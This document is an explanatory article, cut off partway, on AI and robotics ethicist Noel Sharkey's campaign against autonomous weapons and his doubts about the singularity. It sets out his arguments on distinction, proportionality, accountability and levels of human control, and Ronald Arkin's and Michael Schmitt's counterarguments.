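# Noel Sharkey's Singularity 1 on 1 interview on killer robots and the singularity

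## The interview, its guest and its host

Noel Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield and one of the best-known campaigners against autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons, which critics call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human action. *Singularity 1 on 1*, now *Singularity.FM*, is an interview podcast that Nikola Danaylov makes in Toronto. Its name refers to the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Sharkey's interview covers both subjects. He wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons, and he doubts the prediction of a singularity.

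Singularity Weblog, the podcast's home site, has no entry for Sharkey in the 10 July 2026 version of its post index, so the interview's date, length and wording are unconfirmed. His views are recorded in his papers and in other interviews going back well over a decade.

### Noel Sharkey

Sharkey has a doctorate in psychology and came to robotics from that field. He worked in computer science at Yale and in psychology at Stanford, then at Essex and Exeter, and took up a chair at Sheffield in 1994. His early research was in neural computing and genetic algorithms, according to *Noel Sharkey*, a 2018 speaker's biography from Aarhus University. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by making small changes to the strength of the connections, whereas a conventional program follows rules written in advance. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate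 solutions, keeps the better ones, and varies them for the next round. Sharkey was also the founding editor of *Connection Science*, an academic journal for work on neural networks.

Sharkey's background gives his views on weapons some weight. He spent most of two decades working on systems that learn to recognise patterns, so his doubt that a machine can recognise a civilian is based on experience in the field. That doesn't settle the matter, because his most prominent opponent, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, is also a roboticist.

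The British public knew Sharkey as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a television series in which amateur teams build machines that fight in an arena. He held the role from 1998 to 2003 and again in the 2016 revival. The machines are robots only in a loose sense, since a team member steers each one by radio. From 2004 to 2010, Sharkey was also a Senior Media Fellow of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research.

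Sharkey turned to ethics midway through that fellowship. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's short biography, *Noel Sharkey*, he has concentrated since 2006 on the ethical, legal and human rights issues that robots and AI raise in areas including weapons, child care, elder care, policing, border control, surgery, transport, sex, and racial and gender bias in algorithms. His work on weapons brought him the headlines. In August 2007 he published "Robot wars are a reality" in *The Guardian*, and two years later one of his press briefings led to more dramatic coverage. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) remarked drily that a professor who used such titles was clearly keen to catch people's attention. Sharkey's explanation was that armed forces had begun to use unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch, and that robots lack the powers of discrimination the job requires.

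In the same year he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. ICRAC is a non-governmental organisation of academics and other experts that seeks an international treaty against the development and use of autonomous weapons. Few other groups campaigned on the issue in its first few years. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with ICRAC as a member and Sharkey as one of its public faces. Earlier that month Siegel (2013), in *Ban the killer robots before it’s too late*, had pointed readers of the robotics site Robohub to a CNN article by Sharkey that made the same demand.

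Since then much of the work has been diplomatic. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, and ICRAC speaks and submits papers at those meetings. In April 2018 it proposed guidelines for the human control of weapons systems, which Sharkey posted on the committee's site. Before another UN meeting he told Verdict, a technology magazine, that failing to ban the weapons would be a "real danger to humanity". He has also made the case to people with military experience. A UK Parliament transcript lists him as a witness before a House of Lords committee beside Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists him on a broadcast panel with Alex Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory.

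Sharkey's current titles are mostly honorary or voluntary. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung lists him as emeritus professor at Sheffield, chair of ICRAC and co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which he co-founded and which deals with both civilian and military robots. He became chair of ICRAC some time after it was founded, and Aarhus University still listed him as chair elect in 2018.

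Several other long recordings of Sharkey are good substitutes for the missing episode. Robohub's *Robot ethics (Part 1) with Noel Sharkey* (2009) is probably the best place to begin, because the following episode features Arkin, who disagrees with him about a great deal. SuchThatCast's *Noel Sharkey* (2012) lasts 71 minutes and is mostly about robots in battle, with some of his unconventional life story. He explains his opposition to autonomous weapons in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drones podcast* (2014), which is otherwise about remotely piloted weapons. Sharkey's *Interviews on Social Responsibility in Robotics and AI* (2015) is an episode of ICRAC's own podcast. The longest is a two-part conversation on the *Soft Robotics Podcast* in December 2019, which lasts more than two hours according to Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Noel Sharkey*. The same directory lists two BBC radio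 appearances that month, one on brain implants and the other on biased algorithms.

### Nikola Danaylov and the podcast

Danaylov, the host, served in the Bulgarian armed forces and then studied drone warfare in North America, which led to his interest in the singularity, according to Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov on the Future Grind Podcast*. He had therefore connected killer robots and the singularity long before he interviewed Sharkey about them.

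His early writing supports this. A five-part series about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, called "Dawn of the Kill-Bots", is near the bottom of the site's index, just above a post about living forever and a welcome note. One part covers the military robots deployed there. In another, he discusses whether a robot can commit a war crime and imagines a military version of the Turing test (the original tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation). In the opening part, he suggests that the two wars may be the start of a period in which machines make decisions about killing people. This was premature as a description of the equipment, since the armed drones and tracked ground robots of those wars fired when a remote operator told them to. But his guess about where the technology was heading was close to what Sharkey was telling the press at about the same time.

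Danaylov goes by Socrates on air, a name that suits the format, though he insists he did not deliberately choose it. *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (Danaylov, 2016) is an 80-minute conversation in which he is the guest for once. He discusses his wish to build a symposium where people "give birth to their own ideas", and his choice of a long format as the opposite of a TED talk, the short polished lecture that was then the standard way to present technology to the public. Guests get about an hour with one interviewer. Episodes from early 2014 in Digital Podcast's *Singularity.FM show* last between 49 and 59 minutes, apart from a recorded lecture by Danaylov. Recent episodes can last three hours.

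A typical episode starts with the guest's background and work and turns to the singularity later. Danaylov and Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, discussed the ethics of writing software, then the question-answering system Watson, whether intelligence is computable, and finally the singularity and the Turing test. Danaylov and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds robots that look like people, talked about how East and West see robots differently and whether an artificial intelligence needs a body. The podcast is valuable as a source largely because it records views on the singularity from specialists who would never write a paper about it.

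The show began in 2010, though records give different dates. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* dates the feed from 2015 and lists 183 episodes for that year alone. That is far too many for new interviews, so most must be older recordings that Danaylov loaded into a new feed. In March 2026 he spoke of 17 years of interviews, which would put the start in 2009, the first year in the site's copyright notice. By mid-2026 the feed held 335 episodes and roughly 370 hours of audio, including some lectures by Danaylov and monologues of a few minutes as well as interviews.

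The show's guests include both believers in the singularity and doubters. The believers include Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who did most to popularise the singularity, and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the idea its present name. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, argued that superhuman AI would arrive this century. Sharkey would have fit in with the doubters. The linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed the singularity as science fiction and thought the world had more urgent problems, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described it as a religion for geeks. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued that no computer can simulate a brain.

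Danaylov is hard to place between them. He wrote a transhumanist manifesto (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death) and studied at Singularity University, a Californian institute that Kurzweil co-founded. Later he attacked the university in print and adopted the slogan "technology is not enough". Yet in December 2025, when an entrepreneur announced that the foundation of human-level AI might have arrived, Danaylov found the claim credible. Only five months earlier, he had put out an episode with Adam Becker, a science journalist who regards such visions as billionaires' fantasies. His views on weapons have been steadier. In a short episode of 3 March 2026, he told listeners that he had cancelled his ChatGPT subscription because OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon deal after its rival Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance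 and fully autonomous weapons.

### The terms of the two debates

Danaylov once collected seventeen definitions of the singularity, and most of them share one mechanism. If engineers write a program that is as good as they are at writing such programs, it produces a better version of itself, that version does the same job faster, and after enough rounds the engineers can no longer follow what is happening or predict what comes next. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, attributes a similar fear to the physicist Stephen Hawking, that robots will copy themselves and get smarter at an increasing rate until they outsmart people. Bishop thinks Hawking was right to see a grave danger in the wide use of autonomous machines but wrong to tie it to the singularity. A machine can do terrible damage without being clever, so a person can consistently fear killer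 robots without expecting superintelligence.

An autonomous weapon does not have to be intelligent. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives onto the source. The crew chooses the area and time, but the Harpy selects the particular radar, and no one approves that selection before the attack.

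Most of what newspapers call drones work differently. A Reaper, the armed aircraft that Britain flew over Afghanistan, has a crew on the ground who watch its video and decide when to fire. This is called having a human *in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve each attack. In a 2014 podcast, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism could name only three states that had used armed drones (the United States, Israel and Britain). The podcast also discussed a British parliamentary report whose preferred term was "remotely piloted air systems".

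A human *on the loop* has less control, because he or she can stop an attack but it goes ahead if nobody acts. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can work this way. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, while a sailor at a console can stop it. By the definition above, the Phalanx in this mode is an autonomous weapon even when supervised, because it needs no further human action once it is on. The value of the supervision depends on the time available to intervene, which may be a few seconds against a fast missile.

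Much of the argument over such machines depends on two rules from the law of war, both set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. *Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objects. They may attack a soldier with a rifle but not a farmer carrying one to protect his goats, although the two may look much the same from the air. The soldier also stops being a lawful target as soon as he drops his rifle and surrenders.

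*Proportionality* applies after a target has passed that test. Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An ammunition lorry parked beside a block of flats is a military object, so distinction permits an attack on it. But if the blast would probably kill thirty residents and the enemy has a hundred more lorries, the attack is very likely unlawful. It may be lawful if the lorry carries the only shells for a bombardment due that night. The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are excessive, so the commander has to judge each case on what he or she knows before the attack.

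## Sharkey's case against weapons that choose their own targets

When journalists began asking Sharkey about military robots, he read every American military plan for unmanned systems he could find. In an interview for Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled being shocked by the push towards machines that apply lethal force on their own. His article *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) describes the plans as a staged move from a human in the loop, to a human on the loop, to full autonomy. Some of his objections to full autonomy would no longer apply if the machines became good enough, but others would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake, and two of those grow stronger as the machines improve.

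### Civilians and combatants

The best known of these objections concerns the rule of distinction. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argues that robots lack three things they would need to obey it.

One thing these weapons lack is adequate sensing. A camera or an infrared sensor may show that something is a human being, but not much more. The Harpy can check a radar signal against a database of friendly ones, but it can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) made the same complaint about vehicles in *Losing control of our humanity*. Software that recognised shapes could find a tank on a sandy plain but struggled to tell tanks from trucks among trees, and thermal imaging could hardly tell a tank from a school bus.

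The robot also lacks a definition of a civilian, because nobody has written one in terms a computer can use. A programmer can easily type "If civilian, do not shoot", but "civilian" has to refer to something the sensors can measure. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant, and adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian.

Sharkey also argues that these weapons lack common sense. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. In the 2010 interview, he mentioned troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets out of respect. He thinks there may be infinitely many such exceptions, in which case no programmer could list them all in advance.

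Sharkey's point about sensing has held up least well. Image classifiers now easily separate tanks from school buses in ordinary photographs, though smoke, distance and disguise still cause trouble. The missing definition also matters less now, because neural networks, Sharkey's early subject, need no written rule. But someone still has to label the examples. If a photograph doesn't show whether a man with a rifle is guarding goats or walking to an ambush, the people labelling it can only guess, and the network learns their guesses. Sharkey's point about common sense is therefore the part of his objection that still matters.

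Even that part is a claim about what engineers can build. Sharkey suspected in 2012 that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning it would take an impractical amount of computing, but he conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. He also has a bet, for a pint of beer, with Arkin, who expected the technology to be in operation by about 2035. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argues that objections about accuracy concern implementation, not principle, and will fail as the weapons improve. He seems to be right about this. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) goes further and thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

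"Good enough" is a high standard, though. In an invented example that is not Sharkey's, 50 of a town's 1,000 people are combatants, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both combatants and civilians. It correctly flags about 47 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 civilians, which is about 47 people. A weapon that attacked everyone flagged would kill as many civilians as combatants.

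If *p* is the share of combatants in the population and *a* the classifier's accuracy, the share of civilians among the people it flags is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pa*].

At 99% accuracy, about one in six people flagged in the same town is still a civilian. Getting that below one in ten requires accuracy above 99.4%. If the town holds only 10 combatants, the original 95% classifier flags roughly five civilians for every combatant. The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 95% of the time, so it isn't a reason to prefer people over machines. But a commander who hears that a system is "95% accurate" learns very little without also knowing how rare combatants are among the people in view, and in a war against insurgents they are usually rare.

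### Proportionality and responsibility

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce incidental harm, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The American military already had software for the easy problem, called bugsplat. In Sharkey's example, 200 children are in a school near the target, and a better choice of bomb means that 50 die instead of all 200.

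Sharkey can find no unit for that calculation. The law sets no numerical value for an insurgent or a child. The commander must also allow for the chance that the target isn't there. Sharkey cites a CIA drone crew in Afghanistan who mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and fired, killing three people. Later reports described the dead as local men collecting scrap metal.

In the 2010 interview he sketched a test for such decisions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The commander has to judge an attack without knowing the nationality, religion or ideology of the civilians it may kill. Sharkey applied this to a drone strike on a village that killed several children. Senior officers had reportedly known of the risk and accepted it because the target, an al-Qaeda leader, was so valuable. DNA tests then showed that he had not been in the village. Sharkey asked whether the officers would have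 made the same calculation if a party of American schoolchildren had been about to visit.

These examples show how hard proportionality is, but people made every one of those decisions, so they are poor evidence that people should go on making them. The remaining objection is that there is no agreed answer to test a machine against. Engineers could train a program to imitate experienced commanders, perhaps very well, but where the commanders disagree, nobody could say whether the program was right. Better hardware won't change that. The lack of an agreed answer is a reason to want a person who can explain and defend the choice, even if that person chooses no better than the program would.

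A commander could try to avoid the difficulty by limiting, before launch, where the weapon may search, for how long and for what targets. Sharkey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, replies that a target's status can change after launch, for example if a military objective fills with civilians. This is a bigger problem for a weapon that spends a day over a city than for one that spends ten minutes over open sea, where little is likely to change.

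Sharkey's third legal objection is about blame. He says punishing a robot is as pointless as threatening to break the door off a washing machine that leaves stains. The blame could instead fall on the manufacturer, the programmer, the designer, the defence department, the generals or the operator. Sharkey thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander who sent the robot out, the obvious candidate, if the fault lay in the software. He quotes two American lawyers, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that trials after the event are only one way of enforcing the law of war, and that insisting on an individual culprit may block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answers that many more civilians could be in danger without accountability, though neither side offers figures.

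This objection depends on machines making mistakes, which all real machines do. It is also the easiest objection to address by legislation. A state could accept liability for whatever its weapons do, much as the owner of a dangerous animal is liable for a bite. The victims' families could then sue the state, but its liability would not make anyone guilty of a war crime, which normally requires a guilty state of mind, and possibly nobody involved had one.

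### Fast weapons and easier wars

Sharkey argued in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, February 2020) that when two autonomous forces meet, the result may be a disaster even if each works exactly as its designers intended. An army has to keep its combat algorithms secret, or the enemy will design countermeasures, so no one can test in advance how two rival systems will behave together.

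His everyday example is two booksellers on Amazon in April 2011. Each used a simple program that raised its price when the other's went up. Each program was predictable on its own, but within a week their interaction led one seller to ask $23,698,655.93 for a book that usually sold for about $50.

Sharkey then imagines the same thing with weapons in 2040. A sensor glitch leads an autonomous tank on Russia's border to shoot down an airliner, and the two sides' machines begin responding to each other. After 22 minutes, tanks are approaching Helsinki and Kyiv, and jamming has cut commanders off from their own forces. The story is fiction and everything in it goes wrong at once, but the mechanism is plausible. Better machines would not remove it, and faster ones would leave commanders even less time. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, cites a RAND Corporation wargame in which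 the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is limited evidence, because a wargame shows what can happen under its own assumptions and is not a forecast. Escalation is also a much greater worry with large, fast forces facing each other across a border than with a single Harpy looking for a radar.

Sharkey also worries that such weapons make war easier to start. He argues that fear of soldiers coming home in body bags has restrained American governments since Vietnam, and that robots would weaken this restraint. The armed forces wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large attack by robots on the ground and in the air, and the robots would need autonomy because one soldier can't steer several at once. Other countries would follow. Sharkey counted forty-three with military robot programmes, and John Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, warned that some of them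 might copy the weapons without the safeguards.

A flawless robot would make this problem worse, since governments would be more eager to use it. But the objection also applies to remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, which keep their crews out of danger too, and Sharkey doesn't estimate how many additional wars either has caused. A country could also be more willing to stop a massacre if the risk to its own soldiers were lower.

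Finally, Sharkey objects to delegating the decision to kill to a machine at all. *The humanitarian case against killer robots* (2013) reports that he asked in a lecture at Northeastern University, "Who in his right mind would automate the decision to kill?" In *Killing Made Easy*, he argues that even a robot that knew all the laws of war and could discriminate as people do would not be ethical in the way a person is, because laws need interpretation in most real situations. In his 2018 summary, he describes delegating this decision as crossing a fundamental moral line.

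This objection is the only one of Sharkey's that condemns even a perfect machine outright, but it fits awkwardly with his insistence that a robot has no more agency than a washing machine. If so, the robot hasn't decided anything, and the people who built and sent it have killed with an elaborate tool. Robert Sparrow, who co-founded ICRAC with him, acknowledges this difficulty in *Robots and respect*. He argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but concedes that the strongest form of the argument requires us to see the robot itself as the killer. Otherwise the argument rests on conventions about what is disrespectful. Sharkey would do better to argue that the people who sent the robot never considered the particular person it killed, as he does with much better evidence in his work on human control.

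### The five levels of control

Sharkey and Brehm published an early version of the scale in 2014. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), Sharkey used it to replace the vague labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous". In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which ICRAC took to the UN meeting that April, he judged each level.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
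|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | Selects one target | Must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Unacceptable |

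Sharkey rejects level 3 along with fully autonomous weapons, even though level 3 is the ordinary human-in-the-loop arrangement that governments usually offer as reassurance.

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology, the field he trained in. People reason in two ways, a distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Fast, automatic reasoning lets a person ride a bicycle or return a tennis serve. Slow, deliberate reasoning handles unfamiliar problems, but it takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and deliberate reasoning can correct it only if there is time.

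Automatic reasoning is harmless in tennis but dangerous in choosing targets. People who reason this way suppress doubt, so a possible target looks like a certain one. They also invent intentions, as when an observer sees people loading rakes onto a truck and believes they are loading rifles. And they ignore whatever is out of view. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone notices the wolf that is after his goats.

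Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, makes all this worse. Sharkey relies on an experiment by Mary Cummings, an American specialist in how people work with automated systems. She studied an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and reassigning them to new targets. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. At level 3, then, human approval is least reliable when the program is wrong, which is when it is needed. Level 3 might still lead to fewer errors overall than unaided people make, if the program is seldom wrong. But that would do little to support an army's claim that the operator is a safeguard against the program's mistakes.

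Level 2 can have the same problem if the program ranks its list, because a busy operator will tend to choose the target at the top.

At level 4, an attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a time limit, so a confused or distracted operator no longer prevents it, as at level 3. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, but at level 4 doubt leads to an attack unless the operator can resolve it in time. Sharkey says people need at least a minute to think, or they will overlook contradictory information. That figure can only be a rule of thumb, but many defensive systems allow only seconds. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey, who misdates the losses to 2004, blames them on operators having to veto attacks so quickly.

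Sharkey contrasts these with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at a nuclear early-warning centre in 1983 when the computer showed incoming American missiles. Petrov thought it over and reported a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile engines. The story shows the value of having time to think, but Petrov was an unusual man, and Sharkey's own account of automation bias suggests that another officer might well have trusted the computer.

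People can also make serious mistakes when no computer chooses the target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that asks whether certifying weapons should replace human control, discusses a case from Operation Provide Comfort in northern Iraq. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two American helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. Sharkey can fairly answer that hurried pilots do not meet his standard for level 1, which is what he means by meaningful human control.

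### Meaningful human control and the ban

The phrase came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation for which Maya Brehm worked as a consultant. It means that a person must understand and decide on each attack, not just press a button. Roff and Moyes (2021) note that Article 36 wants the control to apply to "individual attacks", while others use the term differently. They also note that people already have limited control over some weapons. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful until somebody says what it requires in practice.

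Sharkey's 2018 guidelines require the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, and able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning. They must actively think about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary, and whom else the attack may harm. There must also be a way to call off the attack quickly. Level 1, as Sharkey describes it, meets all these conditions, and level 2 sometimes can. Approving a computer's choice with a click does not meet them, which is how the psychology supports the legal demand.

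The conditions may be too strict. An artillery commander who fires at map coordinates based on an hour-old report doesn't have full awareness of the target area, and armies have fought that way for more than a century. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's levels, slightly modified, but propose more flexible "if-then" rules under which the required level depends on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. A gun that shoots at missiles over empty sea could then operate with less human control than a drone above a market.

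Sharkey himself does not count the Phalanx as fully autonomous, even in its automatic mode, because it defends one place, does not target people, and runs only when someone switches it on in an emergency. He admits that there is a fine line between such systems and weapons like the Harpy.

Sharkey wants a treaty because he doubts that states will catch these weapons in time under existing law. Additional Protocol I already requires states to review new weapons, but a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it. Sharkey reports that American military lawyers had already approved the Hellfire missile and, separately, the Predator drone for surveillance, so they decided that the two together needed no new approval. An autonomous robot could likewise be armed without a new review. Reviewers would also have to rely on trials, because nobody can prove mathematically how such a complex program will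 behave in every situation.

His other reason is military pressure. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and Sharkey expects states to release autonomous weapons in much less desperate circumstances unless a treaty explicitly forbids it. He would model that treaty on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but he observed in 2012 that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since. That changed in the war that began in 2022, in which Russia and Ukraine, neither of which joined the 2008 treaty, have both fired cluster munitions.

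## The case for autonomous weapons, and what their use shows

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist on the other side of Sharkey's bet, also wants to protect civilians, but he thinks autonomous weapons could help. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of research for the US Army, he argues that soldiers have committed atrocities throughout history and that better training has not ended them. He expects a robot that breaks the law of war less often than people do, though not a perfectly ethical one.

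### Soldiers under stress

Much of Arkin's argument concerns fear. A soldier at a checkpoint may be unable to tell whether an approaching car contains a bomb or a family. He could die if he waits, so he has a strong reason to shoot. A robot can hold its fire until it's clear what the car contains, and at worst the army loses a machine. A robot also won't take revenge on a village where a roadside bomb has just killed members of its unit.

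Arkin adds that people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft. In the Patriot losses in Iraq the machine was wrong, so neither case settles whether to trust the person or the machine.

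His main evidence about soldiers' conduct comes from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV, which went to Iraq in the late summer and autumn of 2006. The team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, mostly in units that had seen heavy combat, and asked some questions about battlefield ethics.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
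| Agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Had damaged or destroyed Iraqi property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants, which fits Arkin's account of the cause. But the sample does not represent the whole army, and people may underreport their own misconduct even on an anonymous form. Most of the figures also concern attitudes, and the survey does not compare soldiers with robots.

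Sharkey's story of the troops who took off their helmets for an insurgent's coffin is a partial answer, because soldiers who feel anger can also feel respect or pity. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, makes the related point that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd of their own people, and a dictator with robots would not have to worry about such refusals.

Another weakness of the argument from fear is that the crews of remotely piloted drones don't need to shoot first either, since they may be thousands of miles from the target. A robot's lack of self-preservation is a good reason to take soldiers out of danger, but remote control already does that while leaving the decision to people. To justify taking people out of the decision, Arkin has to show that people at a safe distance still make worse choices than a program would, or that the radio link to them is too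 unreliable.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposed safeguard is the ethical governor, software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine from running too fast. The ethical governor works in five steps.

1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
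2. It checks these statements against prohibitions that programmers have coded from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One violation is enough to block the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack on this kind of target in this area. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least expected harm to civilians.
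5. It compares that harm with a ceiling, which is higher for targets of greater military importance. If the harm is above the ceiling, the weapon does not fire.

If *H* is the lowest expected harm found in step 4, and *L*(*m*) is the ceiling for a target of military importance *m*, the rule is

attack permitted ⇔ no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies, and *H* ≤ *L*(*m*).

The default is therefore to hold fire. The last condition deals with what Sharkey calls the hard problem of proportionality, but only by having people choose the numbers before the mission. A bad ceiling would lead to bad attacks even if the program applied it correctly.

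Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in which an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and officers let them go because they were in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack, because its map marked the cemetery as a protected place. The map would not have prevented an attack if the mourners had still been on the road with the coffin.

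Sharkey's main objection rests on the fact that the governor can act only on what the sensors report. If the recognition software labels a farmer as a combatant, the farmer can still be killed even if every later step works perfectly. In the invented town of 50 combatants and 950 civilians, the governor would allow attacks on the 47 or so wrongly flagged civilians unless another rule prevented them.

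Arkin can reply that a robot can be set to require more certainty than a frightened soldier would, because it can risk letting a real fighter go. Suppose a stricter setting finds only half the combatants but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the civilians. It flags 25 combatants and about five civilians, so the share of civilians among those flagged falls from about half to about one in six. That is a large improvement, but the commander has to accept that half the enemy will escape. The software must also detect when its classifications are uncertain, and neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers about scenes unlike those in their training data.

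Another component of Arkin's design keeps a number called "guilt", which rises when an attack does more damage than the program predicted. The component disables weapons as the number rises. Sharkey made Arkin's work his main example of human terms that obscure what a machine does. That criticism fairly applies to the name "guilt", but a rule that disarms a weapon after unexpected damage may still be sensible.

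A governor would also be useful on weapons that people control. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it, and they fired on the hospital when it seemed to match the description of another building. A program that checked the aiming point against a map of hospitals might have stopped them. Such a program would not need to choose targets, so armies could adopt the best part of Arkin's proposal without building autonomous weapons.

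### The argument that existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, thinks the critics confuse unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he explains that a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate for use against targets in cities, but firing one at troops in open desert could have been lawful. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise a civilian may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships out at sea, where there are no civilians. A commander who knowingly sends the same weapon into a town is already responsible for the result.

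Schmitt also argues that a ban could conflict with existing law, which requires attackers to choose, among means that offer a similar military advantage, the one that will harm civilians least. If autonomous weapons became better than people at sparing civilians, that law could require a commander to use them even though a new treaty forbade it.

His desert example is a serious objection to banning every autonomous weapon. Sharkey's answer, that a target's status can change after launch, is weak in that case. Sharkey's own exception for the Phalanx depends on similar facts about where a weapon is used and what it targets, so the two men are closer on some machines than their conclusions suggest.

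Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman object to a treaty banning autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argue that automation arrives in small steps, each with an ordinary military justification, so it would be hard to define in a treaty which step crossed the line. They also argue that only law-abiding states would give up the weapons. They want the United States to develop standards early, explain them publicly and persuade other countries to follow. Sharkey's doubts about weapons reviews apply to this proposal, since governments review their own weapons and seldom publish the results.

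### Libya and Ukraine

The disagreement about distinction is partly factual, and there is less evidence from actual wars than headlines suggest. The best-known case comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya, which reported in March 2021 on fighting the year before. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

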